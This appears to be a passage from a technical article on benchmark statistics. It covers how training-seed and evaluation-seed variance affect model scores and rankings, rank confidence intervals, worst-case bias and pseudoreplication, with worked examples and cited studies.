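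Jordan notes that the proofs work for any kind of error, so they cover a forecaster's squared error. Independence is harder to satisfy because neighbouring windows in ETTh1 share most of their forecast hours, so a model that is lucky on one tends to be lucky on the next. This shared luck would be counted as real quality in the formula, which would then overestimate V(T). Averaging the errors within long blocks of consecutive windows and treating each block as one example would reduce the problem, but the ETTh1 test segment is too short to give many blocks.

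The correction is also unnecessary when the question is how much retrained models differ on those 145 days. The windows in the segment are then the whole population, so scoring all of them gives the answer directly. The correction applies to claims about other windows from the same source.

### When the seed really matters

The CIFAR-10 runs are all nearly equal in true accuracy, but Jordan found two exceptions to this pattern, unstable training and test data that differ from the training data. One run may not be enough in those cases.

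Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Correction reduced the standard deviation on the test set from 0.80 points to 0.21 for the smaller model, but only from 2.24 to 2.08 for the larger. Nearly all the variation in the larger model was real, so training repeatedly and keeping the run that did best on validation data would help the larger model but hardly help the smaller one.

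A small rise in the spread of test-set accuracy can also hide a large rise in the variance of true accuracy. When Jordan doubled the best learning rate (the step size for weight updates) on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation on the test set rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance of true accuracy increased fivefold.

For the second exception, Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them on its usual validation images and on four other sets.

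| Test images | Corrected standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, collected to resemble ImageNet | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, deliberately different | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, deliberately different | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 |

The same networks performed almost identically on ordinary photographs but clearly differently on drawings, where the variance was more than 50 times larger. Jordan does not know why, but the pattern fits the two-sensor example, in which training on clean data leaves some of a network's behavior dependent on its initial weights, and the resulting differences appear only on unusual inputs.

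In a sensor-fault benchmark, V(T) may therefore be much larger for error under faults than for clean error, even with the same models and windows. If so, adding windows helps a stress test less than an ordinary test, because V(T)/S soon makes up most of the variance. The evidence comes from image classifiers, and the effect could be a quite different size for forecasters.

Jordan's networks also showed little sign of general robustness. Runs that did well on drawings tended to do somewhat better on ImageNet-R, which contains many sketch-like images (accuracy on one explained 14% of the variance in accuracy on the other). For every other pair of test sets, the figure was below 1%. If forecasters behave the same way, a seed that makes a model more resistant to spikes may not make it more resistant to drift, so each type of fault needs its own estimate of V(T).

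### Training randomness as a single source

The additive model has one term, T, for the training seed, although the seed controls the initial weights, the batch order and the data augmentation. Splitting T into separate effects for these sources doesn't work well for long training. Jordan gave each source its own seed and changed one at a time, with 4,000 runs per setting. After 64 passes through the data, changing only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, and changing all three sources gave 0.160. If the effects had added up, changing one source would usually have produced much less variation than changing all three. That was the case after a single pass, when changing one source gave 25% to 40% less variance than changing all three.

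In another test, Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of training and changed nothing else. After 128 passes, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with different seeds. Training is so sensitive to its starting point that even a tiny change can affect the resulting predictions about as much as a new seed does.

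This sensitivity complicates the additive model, but it also makes the training variance V(T) easier to estimate. For a long training run on fixed data, a researcher may only need to vary one random choice between runs. A hyperparameter search changes the model in other ways, so the search itself has to be repeated to measure its variance.

### Seeds and questions in language-model benchmarks

Language-model benchmarks use questions instead of windows. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter language models on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed that set the initial weights. They saved 21 checkpoints of each model and scored every checkpoint on 13 benchmarks.

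They report the standard deviation between seeds next to a 95% confidence interval for a single model, which reflects the limited number of questions. They observe that the seed deviation is generally well below the interval. But the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so a fair comparison divides its half-width by 1.96 to get the standard error. The table does this for some of the benchmarks, in percentage points.

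| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU, choosing an answer letter | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, choosing the answer's text | 14,042 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

After the division, the seed deviation is larger than the standard error on five benchmarks: the three in the table, MATH and TriviaQA. The standard error includes all the seed-by-question interaction as well as the variation in question difficulty. If the questions are independent, interaction alone can't make seeds differ by more than the standard error, so the excess must be a real seed effect, and V(T) must be above zero. On MMLU with answer letters, this effect is at least 0.4 points.

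The two MMLU rows use the same ten models and the same questions. With answer letters, the models scored about 26%, barely above guessing. With answer texts, they scored 37% and varied much less between seeds. V(T) therefore depends on the testing method as well as the training procedure, and a value measured on one benchmark may not hold for another.

The interaction between seed and question can be large even when the total score is steady. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) analyses eight seeds of a 410-million-parameter model from the PolyPythias collection. On HellaSwag, answers varied from seed to seed more than coin-toss answering would produce, and on MMLU they varied less. The paper's explanation is that HellaSwag's wrong answers are written to look plausible, so a small change in the model flips its choice. In the experiment by Madaan and colleagues, which used larger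 models, such flips would mostly cancel over HellaSwag's 10,042 questions. This is consistent with the small seed deviation of 0.21 points.

Wang objects that the spread between seeds on fixed questions ignores the luck of which questions the benchmark contains. The additive model represents this luck as P. Ten seeds of one recipe are all tested on the same questions, so P does not affect their spread, but it does affect a comparison with another recipe. The objection is decisive if the claim is about ability beyond the benchmark. Someone choosing between two data mixes by their score on one fixed benchmark can ignore P.

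Wang also compared pairs of training seeds with a paired test. More pairs differed significantly than expected by chance on Natural Questions, and fewer than expected by chance on HellaSwag. Both results agree with the table.

Language models also have a seed that controls the sampling of words in an answer. Wang points out that this seed acts separately on each question, so a researcher can measure the variance on each question and divide the average by the number of questions. A training seed changes the model that answers every question, so the same calculation would leave out V(T).

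### Components in other benchmarks

Few studies measure both sources, because most leaderboards have no retrained models. Chanin (2026) measures both in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, which researchers hope to interpret. Chanin trained each of four variants of one design with three seeds and scored nine snapshots from each run on 34 metrics. For each metric, Chanin calculated the variances between the variants' averages, between seeds within a variant, and between snapshots of one run, each as a share of their sum.

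| Metric | Between variants | Between training seeds | Between snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Classifying text with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Classifying text with five features, 5 datasets | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Removing a bias by deleting 20 features | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Unlike the worked example, Chanin's analysis did not subtract the noise that remains in the averages, so even random scores would show some variance between variants. To allow for this, Chanin simulated pure noise 5,000 times. The variants' share of the variance exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand simulations. Among the 34 real metrics, it exceeded 0.20 for only seven.

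Repeating only the evaluation makes the five-feature metric look more reliable than it is, because it misses the variation from training. Chanin scored one published autoencoder five times with different evaluation seeds and got a mean of 0.852 with a standard deviation of 0.003. By that measure, a gap of about 0.012 between two autoencoders would be significant. But among the twelve newly trained autoencoders, the training seed accounted for 64% of this metric's variance and the choice of variant for 9%.

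On nine metrics, a different variant ranked first under each of the three seeds. That is fewer than the 13 or so of 34 metrics (38%) expected if the four variants were ranked completely at random, and Chanin treats the result only as an illustration. The shares of variance are imprecise with three seeds. The variance between snapshots also includes real improvement during training, which lowers the variants' share.

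Variance shares from other studies need care because "repeat" can mean different things. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) decomposes the variance across repeated runs of language models and reasoning strategies, question by question. The repeat effect accounted for 0.6% of the variance for models and 1.2% for strategies, but it captures only shifts that affect a whole run. Sampling seeds act on each question separately, so their noise would fall into the unexplained variance, which was about a quarter of the total. The models were not retrained, so none of these figures include training variance.

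Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. Differences in benchmark difficulty accounted for 43% of the variance in scores, the contributor who submitted the model for 9%, and the architecture for 4%. The residual was 15%. Differences in benchmark difficulty cancel out when models take the same benchmarks, so each of the other sources accounts for a larger share of the variance that affects a ranking. The analysis has no term for the training seed, so any training variance is mixed into the contributor, interaction and residual shares. Separating it would require the contributors to retrain their models.

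## When score noise changes a ranking

A ranking depends only on the differences between scores, so noise that moves every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Suppose two frozen forecasters have errors of 0.450 and 0.454 (invented numbers), and a new evaluation seed draws harder windows that raise the errors to 0.462 and 0.466. Both scores have moved by three times the gap between them, but the order is the same. If two models' true errors are 0.4500 and 0.4501, however, a redraw that moves the scores by only 0.0002 in opposite directions can swap them.

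Whether a ranking is stable depends on how much each score varies across evaluation seeds, how large the gaps between scores are, and how much the scores move together.

### The chance of putting two models in the wrong order

Let model A have a lower true error than model B, by a gap δ. One evaluation estimates the gap by subtracting one score from the other. If the estimate follows a bell curve around δ with standard deviation s, the evaluation puts B ahead whenever the estimate falls below zero, which has probability

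P(wrong order) = Φ(−δ / s)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, give the equivalent formula for two independent estimates. In general, s depends on the standard deviations of the two scores, σ_A and σ_B, and on the correlation ρ between them:

s = √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2 × ρ × σ_A × σ_B)

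Suppose the true gap between two models is 0.004 and each score has a standard deviation of 0.006. If each model gets its own random windows and faults, the correlation ρ between the scores is zero, and the standard deviation of their difference is s = 0.006 × √2 ≈ 0.0085. The gap is then 0.47 standard deviations, so the worse model ranks higher with probability Φ(−0.47), or about 32%. Giving both models the same windows and faults raises ρ, and this probability falls quickly.

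| Correlation between the scores | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0085 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.0060 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.0027 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 0.0008 | practically zero |

Each model's score has a spread of 0.006 in every row. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference between the models' scores is a tenth of what it would be if the scores were independent. An evaluator who tested the models on separate draws would need ten times as many draws to rank them as reliably.

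### Giving every model the same draws

To get this benefit, an evaluator generates the test windows and simulated faults once and tests every model on them. Simulation researchers call this common random numbers. The evaluator then uses the paired difference on each window. The table shows invented errors for four windows.

| Window | Model A | Model B | Paired difference (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
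| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 0.450 | 0.460 | 0.010 |
| Standard error | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.004 |

Most of the spread in each model's scores comes from window 4 being hard and window 3 being easy for both models. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each window removes that shared spread, so the standard error of the mean difference is 30 times smaller than the error bars of 0.12 around each mean. Those error bars would overlap almost completely and suggest that the models can't be told apart. Four windows are far too few for a real comparison, but the arithmetic is the same with 10,000.

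Using the same evaluation seed for both models does not guarantee the same faults. Some forecasters sample their forecasts at random, and if one draws from the same random number stream as the fault generator, every fault after the first window will differ from those applied to the other model. Saving the corrupted inputs, or deriving a separate seed for each window-fault pair, avoids this.

Pairing removes only the noise that affects both models alike. If two models do well on different windows, the difference between their scores still depends on which windows the software drew. Pairing also doesn't help much with training seeds. Two different architectures have initial weights of different shapes, so the same seed doesn't give them a comparable start, and Jordan's experiments showed how sensitive training is to its start. If the standard deviation of 0.006 came from retraining, the 32%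 in the first row would apply to one run of each procedure, no matter how many windows the test used.

### Comparing whole rankings

With more than two models, researchers usually summarise the agreement between two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ_S = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. The result is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

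If two neighbours swap places, d is 1 for each and the sum of d² is 2. With seven models, the correlation is 1 − 12/336 = 0.964. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* that the effect of a swap depends on the number of methods. The same swap gives 0.9 with five models and 0.9999 with fifty, so correlations from leaderboards of different lengths are not comparable.

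They also point out that the correlation ignores where in the ranking a change occurs. Swapping first and second place among seven models gives 0.964, and so does swapping sixth and seventh. Reversing the bottom three gives 0.857, although the top four have not moved. Someone choosing a model would care far more about a change in first place, yet swapping the top two gives a higher correlation than reversing the bottom three.

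A simple additional measure is agreement on the winner, the share of redraws in which the same model comes first. It ignores everything below first place and counts a swap between two nearly identical models the same as a large drop in the leader's score. Reporting the gap between the top two models alongside it distinguishes these two cases.

The average correlation also depends on what the researcher redraws. Hewamalage and colleagues define rank stability as the average Spearman correlation between rankings from equivalent datasets, and let the researcher decide what counts as equivalent. Using the forecasts submitted to the M5 competition on Walmart sales data, they randomly split the products in half 76 times. Under the competition's own price-weighted error measure, the average correlation between the halves was 0.29 for the top five methods and 0.56 for the top fifty. When they split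 the 28-day test period in two instead, the correlation for the top fifty was −0.14, so methods that ranked higher in the first fortnight had a slight tendency to rank lower in the second. The longer forecast horizon in the second fortnight may explain part of this.

The error measure had a large effect too. The competition's measure gives heavy weight to total sales for stores and states, which form only a few series. On the sales of individual products alone, the correlation between the two fortnights was 0.74 under the same price-weighted measure. High stability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since ranking the models alphabetically by name would be perfectly stable, as Hewamalage and colleagues note.

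### Regenerating GIFT-Eval with ten seeds

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, measured how much a ranking changes when only the perturbations are redrawn. They perturbed GIFT-Eval, a public collection of forecasting tasks, by strengthening a feature already present in each test window, such as its trend or seasonal pattern. They drew the amount of strengthening at random, three times for each window and feature. For a trend, they multiplied the slope by a factor between 1.25 and 3.

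They regenerated these perturbations with ten seeds, keeping the pretrained models and the choice of source windows fixed. They scored only the 97% to 98% of windows whose perturbed versions passed the quality checks under all ten seeds. For each seed, they scored all the models on the same perturbed windows, so the comparison used common random numbers.

They used two measures, the scaled forecast error (MASE) and what they call Forecast-Change NRMSE, which compares the change in a model's forecast with the change in the true values when the feature becomes stronger. A Forecast-Change NRMSE of 0 means the forecast changed exactly as the true values did, and a forecast that ignores the change scores 1.

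| Suite (forecast horizon in steps) | Models | Measure | Standard deviation across seeds, as a share of the mean | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (30–60) | 7 | Forecast error | 0.27–0.42% | 0.987 |
| Short (30–60) | 7 | Response to change | 0.38–0.81% | 0.987 |
| Medium (480–600) | 6 | Forecast error | 0.18–0.26% | 1.000 |
| Medium (480–600) | 6 | Response to change | 0.76–2.15% | 1.000 |
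| Long (720–900) | 6 | Forecast error | 0.35–0.56% | 1.000 |
| Long (720–900) | 6 | Response to change | 0.72–1.67% | 1.000 |

The ranking on the Medium suite never changed, even though response scores varied by up to 2.15%. Forecast errors on the Short suite varied by at most 0.42%, but the ranking did change because some of the models there are almost tied. TimesFM 3.0 and Toto 2.0 share first place with a mean error of 1.29, each with a standard deviation of 0.004. The bottom three models are also only about 0.01 apart.

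The mean correlation of 0.987 probably comes from the same two neighbouring models swapping places in two of the ten seeds. Ten seeds give 45 pairs of rankings. With that swap, 16 pairs would have a correlation of 0.964 and the other 29 a correlation of 1, giving a mean of 0.987 and a standard deviation of 0.017. Zhang and colleagues report these figures for both measures but don't say which models swapped. For the response measure, it was probably the models in fourth and fifth place, which have the closest scores (0.707 and 0.710), and that swap would affect few decisions. For forecast error, it may have been the top two. In that case, two seeds chosen at random would agree on the winner only 64% of the time, despite the mean correlation of 0.987.

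The experiment is good evidence that the random strength of the perturbations has little effect on how these checkpoints rank on these windows. It did not redraw the source windows or the months they come from, or retrain the models, so the 1.000 values don't account for variation from any of those.

### Why resampled ranks mislead near ties

A confidence interval for a rank is a range of places that should contain a model's true place with a stated probability, usually 95%. The obvious method is to bootstrap the test windows, rerank the models on every resample, and keep the middle 95% of each model's places. This works when the gaps between models are large compared with the noise, but fails when some models are tied or nearly tied, which is when an interval would be most useful.

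The bootstrap fails because it treats the observed gap as the true one. Suppose A and B are exactly tied, and noise in the test puts A ahead by 1.5 standard deviations of the difference. The resamples then scatter around that accidental lead, and A comes first in Φ(1.5), or 93%, of them. In a fresh test, A would come first half the time. More windows don't help, because a larger test shrinks the accidental lead and the scatter of the resamples in the same proportion.

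Hall and Miller calculated bootstrap ranks for five tied items, where one item scored one standard deviation too high by chance and the other four had no error. In a fresh test, each item's rank should average 3 with a variance of 2. The bootstrap gives the lucky item an average rank of 1.95 with a variance of 1.4, so it places the item too high and understates the uncertainty in its rank.

The problem gets worse with many items. Suppose fifty models are nearly tied, and the one that is truly best, by a small margin, comes 20th in the test. Its rank in the resamples will scatter around 20th, so the interval will often exclude its true rank of 1. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, show that when more than two items are tied, the bootstrap interval contains the true rank less often than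 it should, with a probability that tends to zero as more items are added.

Hall and Miller's remedy is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws fewer observations in each resample than the dataset contains. Smaller resamples are noisier, so accidental gaps no longer look large next to the scatter, and near ties are treated as ties. They applied it to 75 Australian secondary schools, ranked by the share of exams that earned a credit. The ordinary bootstrap gave intervals averaging more than 14 places wide. Resampling 35.5% of each school's exams made them 58% wider on average, and the widest covered 81% of the possible ranks. The method still requires a choice of resample size, and it can fail when gaps are neither clearly large nor negligible. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against bootstrap-based intervals for ranks because they tend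 to be too narrow when institutions differ little.

### Rank intervals from paired differences

Mogstad and colleagues avoid resampling ranks. For each item, they calculate intervals for the differences between it and all the others, wide enough that all the intervals are correct at once with 95% probability. Then they count:

lowest possible place number = 1 + number of items that are clearly better

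highest possible place number = total number of items − number of items that are clearly worse

One item is clearly better or worse than another if the interval for their difference lies entirely on one side of zero. Mogstad and colleagues illustrate the method with five areas of the United States, ranked by how well children from low-income families do as adults. Trenton came third. One area was clearly better, one was clearly worse, and the other two could not be separated from it, so the interval for its rank runs from second to fourth. Ties cause no difficulty, because the interval for a difference of zero usually includes zero, which leaves the tied items unseparated.

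A 95% guarantee can mean that the interval for one model chosen in advance is correct 95% of the time, or that the intervals for all models are correct together 95% of the time. A reader who picks out the top model after seeing the leaderboard needs the second guarantee, which requires wider intervals.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, used the same kind of counting to rank 15 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They took existing records of right and wrong answers, with 100 questions sampled from each subject and 100 wordings of the prompt, and compared every pair of models with a paired test. They used Holm's method to tighten the significance threshold to allow for the number of tests. They repeated the analysis with three definitions of the unit that the test treats as random.

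| Unit treated as random | Number of units | Rank intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Each single answer | 570,000 | One place for every model |
| Prompt wording | 100 | Similar to single answers |
| Subject | 57 | Overlapping; for example, three models could be fourth |

All three analyses give the same average difference between two models but different estimates of its uncertainty. The smaller number of subjects does not explain the wider intervals, because a random sample of 57 wordings gave results consistent with all 100. Models are good at different subjects, while changing the wording affects them more evenly.

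The narrow intervals in the first row are correct only for these questions and wordings. Treating the 570,000 answers as independent ignores that answers to the same question, or within the same subject, tend to be correlated. The subject-level intervals better indicate how the models would rank on new subjects, if those resemble the 57 that MMLU's designers chose. None of the intervals includes training variance, because each model is one fixed checkpoint.

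A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. When Neuhof and Benjamini counted one model as better than another only if it led by more than two percentage points, the intervals overlapped under all three definitions. They also found 27 subjects, including virology, on which 14 or all 15 of the models could have been in the top three, so those subjects contribute almost nothing to the ranking.

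Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) resample whole forecasting tasks in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 tasks built from 96 datasets. For each of 1,000 bootstrap samples, they draw 100 tasks with replacement and keep all the models' errors on a task together, so the comparison stays paired. The models and their errors on each task stay fixed. They then calculate intervals for each pair's win rate (the share of tasks on which one model beats the other) and average reduction in error. They give no intervals for a single model's average score, because these would ignore the correlation between models.

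Bootstrapping the difference between two models avoids the problem with bootstrapped ranks. On probabilistic forecasts, Chronos-2 was significantly better than every other model. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 came second and third, with average win rates of 83.3% and 79.6% against the other models, but their intervals overlapped heavily, and Shchur and colleagues conclude that either could come second on a different collection of tasks. On point forecasts, TiRex had the higher win rate (77.0% against 76.1%), but TimesFM-2.5 had the slightly larger reduction in error relative to a simple baseline (30.2% against 30.0%).

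A user who needs only a good model may not need a complete ranking. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) proposes a procedure that returns a set of models containing the best one with a chosen probability. The procedure tests whether all the models are equally accurate, removes the worst if the test rejects this, and repeats until the test no longer rejects. Less informative data leave more models in the set. Membership alone therefore doesn't show that a model is good, since a model can stay in the set because there was too little data to rule it out.

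### The worst of several noisy scenarios

A stress test often reports a model's worst result over several faults, which on average overstates the degradation. In the earlier example, both faults had a true degradation of 1.300, but the larger of the two estimates averaged about 1.306.

For two faults with the same true degradation, the size of the bias follows from a simple identity. The larger of two numbers x and y is

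max(x, y) = (x + y) / 2 + |x − y| / 2

The first part averages to the true value. The average of |x − y| is s × √(2/π), where s is the standard deviation of the difference, so the bias is half of that, about 0.4 × s. In the earlier example, each estimate had an independent error of 0.010, so s is 0.014 and the bias is 0.006. With eight tied faults the bias grows to 0.014, so a true worst-scenario degradation of 1.300 would be measured as 1.314 on average. If one fault is much worse than the rest, there is almost no bias. Noise that all the faults share, such as an unusual sample of windows that raises every ratio, adds no bias because it shifts all the estimates together.

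The maximum of several noisy scores is biased upward, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A has a degradation of 1.300 under all eight faults, and model B has 1.310 under one fault and much less under the others. A has the better worst case, but its reported maximum averages 1.314 and B's averages 1.310. Averaging the reported maxima over many evaluation seeds would make the wrong order more certain, because every seed has the same bias. The evaluator should instead average each fault's degradation over the seeds and then take the maximum. With five seeds, that would lower A's average to about 1.306 and restore the correct order.

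Small errors in the estimates can change which fault ranks worst while barely changing the worst score. Suppose the true degradation is 1.305 for a stuck sensor and 1.300 for spikes, again with independent errors of 0.010. Spikes then score worse with probability Φ(−0.005 / 0.014), or about 36%. The reported maximum averages about 1.309 and typically varies by less than 1% from run to run. An engineer who repairs the fault ranked worst would choose the wrong one in more than a third of runs.

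For a fairer estimate, the evaluator can split the draws, using one half to identify the worst fault and the other to measure its degradation. Luck in the first half then can't inflate the measurement, though the result will be slightly below the true maximum whenever the evaluator picks the wrong fault. The same procedure corrects the winning score on a leaderboard, which is too low on average because it is the lowest of several noisy errors.

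## Mistaking evaluation noise for training noise, and the reverse

Standard deviations across evaluation seeds and across training seeds look alike in a results table because both usually follow a ± sign. A researcher who confuses them can reach a false conclusion even after pairing every comparison and averaging over thousands of windows.

### Counting repeated tests as trained models

Suppose a researcher compares two training procedures that are in fact identical. Retraining changes a model's true error with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a new evaluation seed changes a frozen model's score with a standard deviation of 0.004 (invented numbers). The researcher trains one model with each procedure, scores each model under five evaluation seeds, and applies an ordinary t-test to the two groups of scores:

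t = (difference between the two averages) / (s × √(2/n))

Here n is the number of scores per model and s is the standard deviation of the scores within each group, about 0.004. With n = 5, a difference is significant at the 5% level when |t| > 2.31, which requires a gap of about 0.006. The true errors of two independently trained models usually differ by much more than that, because their difference has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2 = 0.028.

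The false-alarm rate follows from comparing the two parts of the fraction. Write σ_T for the training deviation and σ_E for the evaluation deviation. The difference between the averages has variance 2σ_T² + 2σ_E²/n, but the denominator allows only for 2σ_E²/n. The t value is therefore too large by a factor of

√(1 + n × σ_T² / σ_E²) = √(1 + 5 × 25) ≈ 11.2

The test reports a significant difference whenever the correct t value exceeds 2.31 / 11.2 = 0.21 in absolute value, which happens 84% of the time when there is no real difference. Adding evaluation seeds raises this rate, because the neglected term is proportional to their number, n.

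| Evaluation seeds per model | Chance of declaring a difference between identical procedures |
|---|---|
| 2 | 61% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 100 | 97% |

Pairing is good practice for comparing frozen models, but it also makes this mistake worse. If both models are evaluated on the same windows and faults and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, a paired test on five seeds gives a false alarm 94% of the time.

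The test's conclusion about the two models is valid, as it was when Reimers and Gurevych compared a network with itself. Extending that conclusion to the training procedures requires assuming that retraining would not change either model's error. Under that assumption, σ_T is zero in the formula, so the factor is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Without it, the researcher has to train several models with each procedure and enter one score per model in the test. The spread within each group then includes training variance, and the false-alarm rate is again 5%.

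Stuart Hurlbert (1984) named this error pseudoreplication in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. In one of his examples, a researcher tests a herbicide that has no effect on beetles by spraying one half of a field and sampling both halves. The halves happen to differ slightly, with 52 and 50 beetles per square metre. At the 5% level, the chance of declaring a herbicide effect is 6% with three samples per half, 16% with 30 and 88% with 300. If the researcher instead assigns many small plots to the two treatments at random, the chance stays at 5% however many plots there are. Each half-field corresponds to one trained model, and the samples correspond to evaluation seeds.

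Hurlbert found the error in 48 of 176 ecological experiments, almost half of those that used significance tests. Hurlbert accepted taking many samples from each plot, which makes the measurement of that plot more precise, and using a single unit per treatment when the unit is a whole lake. But Hurlbert objected to significance tests that gave such experiments an "unmerited veneer of rigor". A team that can afford to train a large model only once with each recipe is in the same position. It can report the two models' scores, but a p-value calculated from repeated tests of those models does not apply to the recipes.

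Hurlbert also counted units that share equipment, such as several aquaria on one heating system, as pseudoreplicates, because a single failure affects them all. Training runs that share one hyperparameter search have a similar weakness when the claim also covers the search.

### Pseudoreplication in recent machine learning papers

The invented ratio of five between the two deviations is not extreme. *The FID Lottery* trained an image generator with 25 different seeds and drew ten sets of images from each trained copy. FID is a score for image generators where lower is better. Retraining changed it 3.2 times as much as redrawing the images did, and the copies' average scores ranged from 33.75 to 35.42. At a ratio of 3.2, with five sampling seeds per model, the t-test would find a difference between two models trained with the same recipe about 76% of the time.

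The choice of test questions adds evaluation noise, as evaluation seeds do. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and compared data sets and recipes by their scores on a 1,000-question test, with one training run for each. The choice of questions gives a test of that size an error bar of about ±3.4 points. When scores did not improve, they first blamed the training data and built five more data sets over several weeks. Then they retrained one configuration with three seeds and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every difference they had been interpreting, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

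The question-sampling error bar was correct for each trained model, but it left out the larger source of variation between recipes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the standard deviation of 4.4 points to calculate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and that a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. They estimated that deviation from only three runs, so it is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. One accuracy effect, a 6.9-point difference between recipes, held up because it was based on 15 separately trained models.

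Other repeated measurements of one run can also inflate the sample size. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) deliberately includes an invalid analysis alongside its main one, treating 90 pairs of scores as independent. The pairs share datasets and training regimes, and two ways of selecting a checkpoint give two readings of the same run. Treating them as independent overstates the sample size about tenfold. The differences are statistically significant in this analysis, but not when the sample size is the number of independent cells of the experiment.

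*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats each training run as the unit of analysis and the checkpoints saved during it as repeated measurements. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) likewise bases its intervals on three training seeds and does not count bootstrap samples from one checkpoint as extra runs. Its intervals are wide because, with three runs, a 95% interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations to each side.

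*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) identifies the right unit as the level at which the experiment independently draws new conditions. That level is the training run for a claim about a training procedure, and the draw of a window and a fault for a claim about a frozen model's error under simulated faults.

### Reading a seed deviation as a confidence interval

A small deviation across seeds can also make a score look more precise than it is. In *VANTAGE-Bench*, Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models that interpret images and video, using footage such as warehouse and traffic recordings. They ran one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with three different seeds. They also resampled the test items 10,000 times to get a 95% interval for each score.

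| Task | Score of Qwen3-VL-8B | Standard deviation over three seeds | 95% interval from test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying events | 59.39 | 0.31 | ±7.64 |
| Answering questions about video | 66.44 | 0.09 | ±2.68 |
| Pointing to a location | 68.56 | 0.42 | ±2.94 |
| Captioning events in video | 29.64 | 0.32 | ±2.26 |
| Tracking an object | 33.12 | 0.40 | ±2.90 |

The model always picked its most likely next word, so changing the seed had almost no effect. All three runs used the same 163 items, so the deviation of 0.31 in the event-verification score doesn't show how much the score would change with different items. A reader who took 0.31 as the score's uncertainty would treat a two-point lead as decisive without evidence that it would hold on another set of items. Bhat and colleagues warn that the seed deviations show only that a score is reproducible and are no basis for judging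 whether two models differ.

They recommend the item intervals for that purpose, and conclude that a two-point difference is meaningful for locating a described object, where intervals are about ±1, but not for event verification. This is much closer to the right answer, but comparing event verification scores such as Gemini 3.6 Flash's 82.0 ± 6.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 76.1 ± 6.7 still requires paired differences.

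For tracking, Bhat and colleagues resampled whole object tracks instead of single video frames, because frames from the same track are strongly correlated. Treating each frame as independent would have been another case of pseudoreplication.

Deviations across training seeds have the same limitation when every retrained model is scored on the same test data, for example when five copies of a forecaster are scored on the same 145 days of ETTh1.

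The deviation also depends on what the researcher averages before calculating it. *GlucoPRISM* (2026) pretrains a model on glucose measurements, changing only the pretraining seed between runs, and tests it on 14 combinations of task and patient group. Within a single combination, the deviation across seeds is 1.56 points, but for the average over all 14 it is only 0.15, because much of the noise cancels. The smaller figure is the relevant one for the headline average.

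That smaller figure came from three seeds, and it rose to 0.53 when the team used six. If the noise in the 14 combinations were independent, the average would vary by about 1.56 / √14 = 0.42, so the three seeds probably gave unusually similar results by chance.

### Counting test noise as training variance

The reverse error occurs when a researcher trains many models, tests each one once on fresh random draws, and attributes the whole spread in scores to training. In the earlier example, the standard deviations could be swapped so that retraining contributes 0.004 and testing 0.02. The scores of ten models, each with its own evaluation seed, would then have a standard deviation of about 0.0204. The researcher might conclude that training is unstable and keep only the best of the ten.

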